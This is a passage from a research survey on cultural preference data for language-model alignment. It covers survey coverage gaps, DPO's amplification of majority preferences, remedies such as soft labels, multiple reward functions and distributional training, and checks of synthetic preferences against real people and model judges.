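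A better remedy is to include everyone from the group in the full national sample, giving their pairs less weight when the aim is to match national opinion. A group of 1% would still supply only about a dozen people. Sorting data by country also splits peoples who live in several countries. Kurds, for example, would appear as small minorities in several national samples, if at all.

The joint file of the two value surveys covers 92 countries and territories, so at least 101 of the 193 United Nations members have no respondents. Survey-based data leaves out whole countries, while web text covers every region but in very unequal amounts. PLURAL, for example, has the same number of people from each of its 20 countries and none from anywhere else.

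For a country without a survey, averaging its neighbours' results may be safer than relying on the generator for the values, as Wang's European study suggests. Averaging would work less well where the neighbours have no surveys either, and it assumes that values differ little across borders.

### Questions no survey asks

A questionnaire for 92 countries can only include questions that make sense in all of them. This rules out many of the questions that matter most in one place, such as how large a bride price a family may reasonably ask for, or which brother should inherit the house. A survey may establish that children have a duty to their parents but not help answer a daughter who asks whether that duty extends to her husband's parents.

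The generator can invent a scenario about in-laws, but applying a respondent's survey answer to that scenario involves guesswork. Asking people directly is more reliable. A short local questionnaire, written by people who know which questions cause arguments in their community, could supply seeds that the international surveys lack. Its results would not be comparable across countries, but a preference dataset doesn't always need them to be.

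### Practice that nobody has written down

Texts can fill some of these gaps, but a method that relies on them, as UPDESH relies on Wikipedia, inherits their omissions. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much texts omit. The researchers used three methods to collect the names of cultural items, such as dishes and festivals, for 29 countries.

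They began with Wikidata, a large open database, where most of the entries they wanted were in English, whatever the country. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the list for each country and subject and asked it for 30 more items, repeating the request ten times. Finally, they asked people in nine countries, including Ghana, Indonesia and Mexico, to contribute examples of food, clothing and festivals. This added about 200 items per subject that neither the database nor the model had supplied. It is unclear from the wording whether that is the total for all nine countries or the figure for each.

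Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of everything collected. The written sources covered food and clothing poorly, and both vary by district and change quickly.

Native annotators reviewed only the 30% of model-generated items that were least popular in web searches, leaving the other 70% unchecked. The researchers kept a reviewed item if at least one in three annotators accepted it, because a dish may be familiar in only one part of a country. This lenient rule helps keep regional customs in the data but also lets in more mistakes.

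These items are names of things, so they add knowledge rather than values. Unwritten values are probably harder to collect. A family may have firm but unstated expectations about who looks after a widowed father. A contributor can name a festival dish far more easily than explain when hiring a carer would be shameful.

### When all the data are in English

PLURAL's pairs are all in English, including those based on interviews in Japan and Brazil. This makes the countries easy to compare and lets researchers use one generator for all of them. But many users in those countries will write in their own language, and training in English may not carry over fully to other languages.

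Results from Sahu and colleagues illustrate the risk. They trained the unfinished Tiny Aya, which had already learned from text in many languages, on English instructions alone. It then scored 52.0% on mathematics problems in English and 5.2% in Thai. Training on a multilingual version of the instructions raised these scores to 64.0% and 55.6%. An assistant that already answers well in Thai should lose far less from training on English preference pairs, and results on mathematics may not apply to values. Still, developers need to test the trained model in the languages people will use.

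English also cannot express some preferences. Japanese and Korean speakers choose verb forms that show respect or familiarity, so two replies to a daughter could give the same advice while one addresses her far too casually. In English translation the replies might be identical, and a model could not learn the preference from them. Stepanyan and colleagues had people translate food and clothing terms for a related reason, since translating *kimono* as "dress" would lose what makes it Japanese.

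Writing preference pairs in each country's main language would solve only part of the language problem. Stepanyan and colleagues assigned one language to each country and acknowledge that this fails in places like India and Nigeria. Someone who speaks a minority language at home may have answered the survey in the national language, and a generator can't recover how they would have worded their answers in their own.

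## What training keeps and loses when preferences conflict

A model trained on every side of a contested question, in the right proportions, can still take one side almost every time. DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another, so respondents who disagree push the relative probability in opposite directions. Under some simplifying assumptions, one can calculate the probabilities the model learns.

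### The result for a split vote

Suppose thousands of pairs contain the same question about the widowed father and the same two responses. Response A advises the daughter to go home, and response B advises her to hire a carer. A share $p$ of the pairs prefers A, and the rest prefer B. Let $\Delta = h_\theta(x,A) - h_\theta(x,B)$ be the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss. The average loss is then

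$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\,p\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - p)$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. Solving for $\Delta$ and turning the log ratios back into probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

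If 70% of the pairs prefer A, $\beta$ is 0.1 (PLURAL's setting) and the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the odds of A over B are $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,784 to 1. Odds that matched the respondents would be 70 to 30.

The model's implied probability that a person prefers A, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, is 0.7, which matches the vote. But the odds that the model *writes* A are the odds of that preference raised to the power $1/\beta$. RLHF has the same exponent because both methods have the same objective. Halpern and colleagues call this amplification of majority views *preference collapse*.

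With an even reference, the optimum gives these shares of A among the two answers:

| Pairs that prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

Setting $\beta$ to 1 solves the problem only when the reference model is equally likely to write A and B. If the reference model instead gives A a log-probability of −120 and B one of −110, B starts out about 22,000 times more likely. With 70% support for A and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model then writes A only 18% of the time. Support has to reach about 73% before A becomes the more common answer. As support increases from 65% to 80%, A's share of the answers rises from 2% to 98%.

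The same formula can shrink or exaggerate differences between countries. If 60% of people in one country and 70% in another favour going home, separate models trained for the two countries recommend it 98.3% and 99.98% of the time, so the 10-point gap shrinks to about 1.7 points. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the models recommend it 88% and 12% of the time, and the 10-point gap grows to 76 points.

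### Why real training stops short

The calculation assumes that every pair contains the same two texts, that the model can set their odds without affecting anything else, and that training continues to the optimum. It also covers only the odds of A against B, but a real model can write many other answers.

The first assumption does not hold at all for PLURAL. Its generator writes new scenarios and responses for each respondent, so each response normally appears only once, as either preferred or dispreferred. Preferences from two respondents who disagree affect each other only if the model treats their scenarios as similar. The model may instead learn when to give each answer, for example from the speaker's age or job, in which case the disagreement causes no conflict.

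Training also ends early. Agarwal and colleagues went through the data once in batches of 32, which for India's 18,096 pairs means about 565 updates to a small adapter. The ratio may therefore not reach its limit of 4,784 to 1. But if both responses are 200 words long, reaching it would only require raising the probability of each word in A by about 2% and lowering that of each word in B by the same proportion.

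### More than two answers

When a dataset compares many responses to a question, the two-response formula no longer gives the odds. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a weaker result for this case. With unlimited data, DPO raises responses over the reference in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Here, a response's normalised Borda count is

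$$\text{NBC}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to an alternative $y'$ drawn from the dataset's mix of responses, $\mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid x)$.

In one of their examples, three equal groups judge short, medium and long summaries. The same numbers could describe advice about the father:

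| | Go home | Hire a carer | Share the work with siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Sharing the work has the lowest average. But two groups mildly prefer sharing to going home, and only one strongly opposes it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, sharing wins 50.3% of the time against both going home and the carer, so the Borda count ranks it first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". On a contested question, a compromise that few people mind may be good advice. But DPO would favour it because the data don't record how strongly people feel, and nobody would have decided that compromise was the goal.

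The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another of their examples, with two groups and three responses, raising the third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To see how common this is, the researchers estimated how much political groups value each option in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top choice on 136. For half of the 306, a mix less than 0.23 from an even one in total variation distance was enough to change the ranking. The researchers calculated these results from the estimated values, without using a language model.

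In synthetic data, the instructions given to the generator largely determine which answers are compared. PERSONA compares each preferred answer with a generic one, and Cultural Palette compares each preferred answer with answers from four other continents. A developer who asks the generator for more stereotyped answers to use as rejected examples could therefore change which of two serious answers ranks higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

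Collecting more anonymous votes would not reveal which answer has the highest average value. Suppose a third of people strongly prefer A, by 5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the rest mildly prefer B, by 1.08 points. The vote splits evenly, although A has the higher average. If we swap A and B, the vote still splits evenly, but B has the higher average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average value without some information about the voters.

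PLURAL has this information, because each respondent contributes up to 205 pairs. Standard DPO ignores it.

### What PLURAL's models kept

To measure how much of the difference between countries survived, Agarwal and colleagues compared the models trained for the five test countries with one another. They averaged the distance between every two models' GLOBE profiles and divided it by the average distance between the countries' real profiles:

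$$\frac{0.089}{0.494} \approx 0.18$$

So the DPO models kept about 18% of the variation between countries. The researchers then trained other models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the preferred responses. These kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The 30% shows that the dataset contains more signal than DPO extracted, but the fair comparison is between 18% and 23%, because the DPO models had only one pass. Training with DPO for two passes would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the method.

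In theory, supervised fine-tuning should keep more. If a share $p$ of the preferred responses are A and the rest are B, its average loss is $-p\log\pi_\theta(A) - (1-p)\log\pi_\theta(B)$. This is lowest when $\pi_\theta(A) = p$, which has no exponent and doesn't depend on the reference model. With a 70/30 split, a fully trained model would therefore answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. But this argument is about the spread of answers within a country, and Agarwal and colleagues measured differences between countries' average scores.

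The measurement may also hide part of what the models learned. They answered by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next word. If one country's model has a 60% probability of recommending that the daughter go home and another's has a 70% probability, both would probably recommend it every time, and the results would not show the 10-point difference. On a question where the majorities differ, greedy decoding could instead exaggerate the difference. Sampling many answers to each question would avoid both errors.

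The 18% is also based on treating the variation among GLOBE's profiles as the correct amount. If the gaps between countries are larger or smaller among GLOBE's managers than among the survey's respondents, even a perfect training method would not score 100%.

### One model for fourteen countries

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a stronger loss of variation with a different design. They used a single model for all countries. Each prompt described a respondent, including their country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the model had to choose that person's answer to a World Values Survey question.

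The test covered 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan and New Zealand. It had 31 questions, each in three wordings. The researchers built 24,324 training examples from the answers that 20 other respondents per country gave to questions on the same topics. They trained six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters for one pass, using supervised fine-tuning without DPO.

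Both of their measures use the same similarity score. On a scale with $|q|$ options, two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ have the similarity

$$S(y_i, y_j) = 1 - \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{|q| - 1}$$

For questions without an ordered scale, $S$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. *Alignment* is the average similarity between the model's answers and the real ones. *Diversity* is the average of $1 - S$ between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

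Training raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). Diversity fell sharply:

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used per question, before | Options used, after | Answers matching the most common human one, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 57.7% |
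| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 56.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 52.3% |
| People | 37.9 | – | 3.61 | – | 50.0% |

After training, Qwen2.5 gave nearly everyone from Nigeria to New Zealand the same answer to a given question. A second set of six models, trained without the American and Australian data, did no better. Their diversity ranged from 0.5 to 10.6, and four of them were less diverse than the corresponding models in the table.

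Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to models converging on the majority's answer, but their figures only partly support this. The models seem to have become uniform without always converging on the best single answer. Qwen2.5 chose barely more than one option per question, and only 55.6% of its answers matched the most common human one, so on many questions it must have converged on a different answer. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of human respondents chose "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "not very much" every time. The researchers interpret this as a cautious choice in the middle of the range. Judging by the published shares, however, always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on their similarity measure (about 0.80 compared with 0.74).

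The human figure of 37.9 is also hard to match because it compares individuals, so it includes the disagreement within each country. These models also answered by greedy decoding. If 60% of people in one country and 70% in another favour going home, a random person from each will disagree 46% of the time, but a model that has learned both percentages perfectly would give the same answer for both countries. Greedy decoding cannot explain the whole result, because the untrained models also used it and their answers varied much more. Some of that variation may have been wrong, though, and a model that learns how little age or social class predicts a person's answer should respond to them less.

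The effect on minorities is mixed. For the Nigerian group that the models matched least well, training on all 14 countries improved alignment in three of the six models and reduced it in the other three, though only very slightly in one. Removing the American and Australian data evidently did not help this group, because alignment then fell in all six models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning compresses cultural information into a small part of the network. They recorded which internal units were most active for each question, and in most cases fewer than 10% of the units that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. This shows that training reorganised the models' processing, but not that the reorganisation caused the uniform answers, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

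### Separating the countries

The possible remedies aim at different parts of the problem. Suppose that 70% of people in one country and 30% in another, equally large, favour going home. With an even reference, $\beta = 0.1$ and training to the optimum, these would be the shares of answers that recommend it:

| Training method | Country 1 (70%) | Country 2 (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model without the country | 50% | 50% |
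| A DPO adapter for each country | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| One DPO model told the country | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| The same model with soft labels | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Two reward functions, weighted by support in each country | 70% | 30% |
| Training on each country's shares | 70% | 30% |

A model trained on pooled data from the two countries learns nothing from these pairs, since the opposing preferences cancel out. Training a separate adapter for each country, as in PLURAL, removes that conflict but not the disagreement within each country. Adapters are small, but each of the 92 countries in the joint survey would need its own data, training run and tests. The system must also select the right adapter for each user, which is hard when someone grew up in Malaysia and lives in Brazil.

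One model that is given the country in the prompt has the same optimum and takes fewer resources to run. It can also apply what it learns about one country to a similar one, which is useful where data are scarce. But it may ignore the country, as the models in *Aligned but Flattened* largely did. Comparing that study with PLURAL cannot show which design is better, because their tasks, measures and training methods all differ. The designs could be compared directly by training one model on the same PLURAL pairs with the country added to each prompt.

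### Soft labels

Most preference datasets record one winner per pair, even when the people judging it disagreed. A *soft label* instead records the share of people who preferred a response, such as 0.7 for going home. This is much better than a majority vote, which would turn 70% into 100% and push the optimal odds to infinity.

Soft labels do not remove the amplification, however. The DPO loss for one pair labeled 0.7 is identical to the average loss over a hundred copies of that pair with A marked as preferred in 70, so the optimum is again 4,784 to 1. To get answers in the ratio 70 to 30 with an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$, a developer would have to enter a label of about 0.52. The right label also depends on the reference model's odds for each pair.

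Soft labels need several judgements of the same pair, which people rarely provide at scale. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, have a small language model estimate the probability that each person would prefer each response, then replace the least reliable estimates with real answers. Three larger models help find them. If $\hat{p}$ is the small model's estimate and $\hat{\mu}$ the average of the larger ones, the expected error is

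$$s = \hat{\mu}(1-\hat{p})^2 + (1-\hat{\mu})\,\hat{p}^2$$

Suppose the small model is 90% sure that a woman prefers going home. If the larger models agree, $s$ is 0.09. If they put the probability at 30%, $s$ is 0.57, and it makes more sense to ask her. The method can also give more weight to people the estimates currently represent badly, or to a group the developer wants to put first.

Using Ding and colleagues' method to obtain correct labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on estimated labels and training only on correct ones. But the "correct" labels were synthetic preferences from a role-play dataset rather than people's answers. The score also measured only how well the model predicted preferences, and a model trained with DPO can predict them perfectly while writing the majority's answer 99.98% of the time.

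### Several reward functions

Pairwise calibrated reward functions avoid the amplification because each side gets its own reward model. Even if each model favors its side's answer nearly every time, a system that chooses between the models according to their weights will give the two answers in a 70 to 30 ratio.

Halpern and colleagues build such a collection one reward function at a time. They fit the first to the observed shares and each later one to the collection's remaining error, recalculating all the weights after each addition. They trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, two to four reward functions were usually enough to beat the best possible single one, and the gains levelled off at around six.

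The reward functions captured different preferences, since they ranked the same 100 responses to a prompt in clearly different orders. Halpern and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model on each reward function, so they could not test whether the final answers would be as well calibrated.

Each added reward function increases training time and needs its own version of the language model. Even if the collection of reward functions matches the share of people who prefer each response in every pair, it may not correctly predict how often each of five responses would be people's first choice. Predicting that would require rankings of all five.

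PLURAL does not fit this method as it stands because it has no repeated judgements. A generator could easily supply something similar by writing one scenario per survey question and labelling it with the answers of all 100 respondents in a country. The scenarios would no longer fit each respondent's age or job. The labels would also be accurate only if everyone who gave the same survey answer would make the same choice in the scenario.

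### Keeping track of who answered

If developers know who made each choice, they can correct DPO without training several models. Shirali and colleagues still aim for one model that serves everyone, so their methods address the Borda problem and would not reproduce a 70–30 split. Their simplest correction needs only pairs of judgements known to come from the same person. It uses these pairs to estimate how much preferences vary and adjusts the loss accordingly. In a small simulation, this moved the model from a middling answer that DPO favoured to the answers with the highest average value.

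If every group judges every pair, a modified DPO loss can in theory find the best answer on average. But it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind with the same guarantee must discard the rest. This would waste a lot of cultural data, especially on the questions that divide cultures most. For example, if three groups prefer going home with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, all three agree only 9% of the time.

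The researchers tested the loss on a standard dataset of chatbot responses, which they relabelled for three invented types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. DPO with anonymous labels ordered the responses as the average preference would 67.4% of the time, and the modified loss raised this to 71.7%. To get enough data, they redrew the simulated users' choices until all three agreed, which would be impractical with real people.

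They consider a less direct method more practical. A developer trains a reward model for each group, averages the scores and uses the average to relabel the data for ordinary DPO. This uses every pair, but it requires one reward model per group.

### Training on the shares themselves

A developer who wants the model's answers to match a population can train on the population's shares directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American surveys. The loss is

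$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the share of respondents who chose option $v$ and $Q$ is the probability the model gives it. It is lowest when the two are equal. Supervised fine-tuning on individual answers has the same optimum if the answers occur in the right proportions, but the shares provide the whole distribution at once.

Jo measured the result with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move along the scale, and how far, for two distributions to match. It uses the model's probabilities directly, so greedy decoding does not affect it. The untrained model, a one-billion-parameter Llama, had an average distance of 0.22. Choosing one temperature for all questions reduced this to 0.17, and training reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Training on one topic also improved the match on almost every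 other topic. For example, training on questions about politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

After training, the model answered fewer questions correctly in almost every subject of the MMLU knowledge test. Jo trained another model on short free-form answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and this one improved on MMLU but became worse at creative writing. It left about one in three short stories unfinished and often stopped a joke before the punchline. Because these results come from one very small model, it is hard to know which of these effects would occur in a larger one.

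For the *Family Feud* questions, the match with human answers improved much less. On new questions, the total variation distance was still 0.67 after training, 7 points lower than before. These answers are only a few words long, but for advice about the father, thousands of paragraphs might all recommend going home, and no survey gives the share of people who would choose each one. Someone would first have to group the paragraphs by their advice and decide whether going home for a year and going home for good count as the same answer.

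## Checking synthetic preferences against real people

A model can reproduce the preference shares in its synthetic training data exactly and still be wrong about a country, because those shares may not match what people there would choose. The most direct check would be to show both responses in a pair to people from that country who had no part in making the data, and ask which they prefer for themselves. PLURAL's human evaluation came close, but participants compared trained models' answers rather than the dataset's response pairs, and the analysis used their opinions of what is typical of their country rather than their own preferences.

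Errors in the labels change what the data record about a country. Suppose a share $p$ of people really prefer response A, and each label matches the choice of the person it stands for with probability $q$. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the share of pairs that prefer A is

$$p' = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

and a gap between two countries shrinks by a factor of $2q - 1$. If 70% of people in one country and 30% in another want the daughter to go home to her widowed father, and $q$ is 0.9, the data will show 66% and 34%. With $q$ at 0.6, they will show 54% and 46%. Random mistakes therefore make countries look alike, while mistakes that follow a stereotype can push them apart. A researcher cannot work out $q$ from the dataset alone.

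### From a questionnaire to a situation

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined how well questionnaires predict judgements about concrete situations. (Yao also led the work on CAReDiO.) Their dataset, Re³Culture, comes from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each country. The researchers screened participants on nationality, residence, language, family background and the culture they identified with. They recruited across ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups, but do not claim the samples are nationally representative.

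Participants first completed two standard value questionnaires. They then chose a topic, such as family, and wrote three to five principles for how people should behave. Next they picked a question on that topic, ranked the values that mattered to their judgement, wrote an answer, and listed responses they would consider inappropriate. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected. The dataset covers more than 6,000 situated questions.

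One of the questionnaires gives each person a score on each of ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including conformity and self-direction. People had also ranked values for each situation, and a language model sorted those values into the same ten categories. The researchers checked whether a person's questionnaire scores predicted which of two values that person ranked higher. The predictions were correct about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

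This is partly because priorities change with the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153 on average). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115).

The 53% is not an estimate of $q$ for PLURAL. The language model's sorting mistakes will have pulled it towards 50%, and a general conformity score is much vaguer than an answer about whether children must care for their parents. I expect the narrower question to predict advice about a parent better, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

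Re³Culture also shows that country averages hide differences between demographic groups. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Small groups have noisier averages, which inflates the within-culture figure. But noise does not explain all of it, because restricting the sample to one demographic group moved the estimates further from those of the full sample than drawing people at random did.

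The researchers compared their participants with people simulated by language models, including models fine-tuned on cultural data. The simulations varied less than the real people, and in nearly every culture they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants believed themselves. Evaluations like PLURAL's use community expectations as their standard, which favors simulated preferences. This comparison of real and simulated people does not establish whether training on Re³Culture would produce a better model than training on synthetic pairs.

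Language models also influenced which questions the participants saw. GPT-5.2 screened the candidate questions, and one filter removed any question whose simulated answers didn't differ between cultures, even if real people would have disagreed about it. Participants then kept only the questions they rated as important, realistic and distinctive of their culture. The dataset is therefore well suited to studying situations where people think culture matters, but it can't be used to estimate how often culture matters in ordinary conversations.

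### Values, helpfulness and style

A person may choose an answer because it is clearer, more accurate or better written, whatever values it expresses. To see how common this is, Yao and colleagues went back to PRISM and took the conversations in which Kirk and colleagues had asked people to discuss values or controversial subjects. A language model classified the reasons that participants gave for their ratings. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. (A comment could give several reasons.)

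The researchers divided the pairs into four equal groups by how far apart the answers' values were. The share of comments that mentioned values did not rise steadily with this distance: it was 5.7% for the closest pairs, then 15.5%, 13.9%, and 10.4% for the most distant. People do not always recognise their own reasons, and someone who shares an answer's values may just call it helpful. Still, a label that records only which answer won is weak evidence about values, even when it comes from a real person.

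Re³Culture has people state and rank their values before they write an answer, because people can hold the same position for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the first cared most about accurate, verifiable information and the second about public safety and social order.

The stated ranking carries some information. A language model judged 95.3% of the written answers consistent with their authors' values. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answer unchanged, this fell to 84.5%. But the judge found that the answer clearly followed the original order in only 34.9% of cases. So the answers usually fit the chosen values without showing which mattered most, and a model trained on the answers alone would often miss the ranking too.

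### What changed when native speakers rated the answers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on human preferences with models trained on synthetic ones. Its dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures and 31,700 responses. Language models wrote nearly all the responses, and native speakers rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers selected some questions from existing collections. Native speakers with experience abroad wrote others, using online posts about culture shock to find customs that people at home rarely explain.

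For each training question, the highest-rated response became the preferred one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. The table shows average scores on 150 new questions about Chinese culture, before and after DPO with different datasets. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca are synthetic datasets translated from English. HelpSteer3 contains human judgements, but on general subjects.

| Training data | Preferences | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
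|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback | synthetic | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca | synthetic | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3 | human | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE | human | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

CARE beat both synthetic datasets for all four models. Across all three cultures, it won 19 of the 20 comparisons with them, losing narrowly to UltraFeedback with Llama in Arabic. But there is little evidence in the table that CARE did better because of its human judgements, since HelpSteer3 also has them and did worse than UltraFeedback for three of the four models. CARE's advantage may come from its questions, which are about the cultures being tested.

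One could separate the two explanations by keeping CARE's questions and responses but letting a language model choose the preferred responses. The paper's figures suggest this would work quite well. GPT-4o scored the tests by comparing each answer with a human reference answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native raters. If it used the same reference answers to choose the training pairs, it would probably pick many of the same ones people did.

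This argument applies only to questions with a broadly shared answer, which Guo and colleagues deliberately chose. They left out controversial subjects, such as security concerns about the niqab, because people's views diverge. A typical "opinion" question is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the model answer is that some do and many don't. CARE is therefore mostly a test of cultural knowledge, and we can infer little from its results about the widowed father. The choice of questions also helps explain the raters' high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92).

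Preference training could do little for models that lacked the relevant knowledge. Training on CARE raised Llama's score on Japanese questions from 2.63 to 3.11, whereas a version of Llama with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.69 before any training on CARE's preferences. Native speakers also have gaps in their knowledge. Those asked about the Arabic test questions were confident of the answer to every question on social norms, but only 20% of the questions on language, proverbs and slang.

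### When another model is the judge

A judge can agree closely with human raters and still favour one set of values, so GPT-4o's correlation of 0.93 is not enough to justify replacing them. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a judge matches them exactly except that it adds half a point to every answer that favours independence. If half the answers do so, and they are no better or worse than the rest, the correlation is still above 0.99. A bias that barely changes the correlation could still be larger than the effect of training, since CARE improved Gemma's score on Chinese questions by only 0.41 points and Qwen's by 0.33.

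The risk is greatest when the judge and the generator lean the same way, because the judge may then favour the side that the generator argued more persuasively. Using a judge from another company may not avoid this, since nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way in English.

Judges also become less reliable as questions require more interpretation. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and native speakers rate how relevant a name, custom or object was to a culture. Agreement was 0.28 between Claude and the native speakers and 0.38 between pairs of native speakers, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The judge had no reference answer, and even the people agreed only moderately, so it is unclear what ratings a better judge would have given. Feng and colleagues conclude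 that people have to define what is being measured and calibrate the judge before it is used at scale.

Some tests have a judge model identify the culture an answer reflects. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), the judge picks the most likely of six cultures, one of which, "African", covers a whole continent. The judge's instructions list values and tone, but also "cultural cues", so a local name could be enough to determine its choice. The test would then measure how recognisable an answer is, a weakness it shares with CAReDiO's representativeness score.

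### Taking away the names

Feng and colleagues measured how much names and wording contribute to this kind of recognition. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, covering 18 occupations. The models completed short sentences and wrote stories and news reports. From the stories and reports, the researchers extracted 4,562 "cultural markers", including place names, dishes, festivals and values.

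Claude rated how relevant the markers were to each of the three language contexts on a scale from 1 to 7. Markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for their own language's context than for the other two, depending on the language and the type of text. At first this looked like strong evidence of cultural grounding.

The researchers then trained a classifier to guess the source language from a marker's embedding. They tested it on the original markers, on English translations, and on translations in which a program had replaced every name it detected with the same word. The scores are averages of the accuracy for each language:

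| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The first drop is unsurprising, since a classifier can recognise Chinese characters without understanding the culture. The second shows how much the classifier still relied on names after translation. It still performed well above chance, perhaps because of words like "croissant" or "abacus", which are cultural but aren't evidence of what anyone thinks people should do.

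The masking program also replaced events, works of art and nationalities, so it probably removed some real cultural content. The 55.8% is therefore not an exact measure of the culture left once superficial cues are gone. The result covers only the 6.6% of stories and reports that contained a marker, and the classifier saw individual markers instead of whole texts.

For synthetic preferences, correctly identifying a country is therefore weak evidence of cultural grounding until someone repeats the test without local words. PLURAL's 78.0% accuracy at identifying a respondent's country can be compared with the result after translation, since its pairs were already in English. Masking names, dishes and words like *oyakoko* would show how much of that accuracy depends on vocabulary.

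Which words need masking depends on the language. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues deleted names and words such as "she" from stories and had a classifier guess the main character's gender. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.999 to 0.634 on English stories but only from 0.998 to 0.994 on French ones, because French adjectives and participles still indicated the gender. Japanese and Korean verb forms could similarly reveal how a speaker relates to a parent even after every name is removed.

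### Learning from what people do

If people's comments and questionnaire answers are poor guides to their values, researchers could look at their behaviour instead. Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALPHA* with about 1.5 million adverts from Meta's public library, which records the region, age and gender of the people each advert reached in the United States. They adjusted these figures for the size of each group and treated the groups with the highest adjusted figures as the most interested.

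They built 50 million training examples from these records. In some, the model had to predict which group an advert would appeal to most. In others, it had to write an advert for a given group or rewrite one for a different group. None of the examples contained a survey question or an annotator's opinion.

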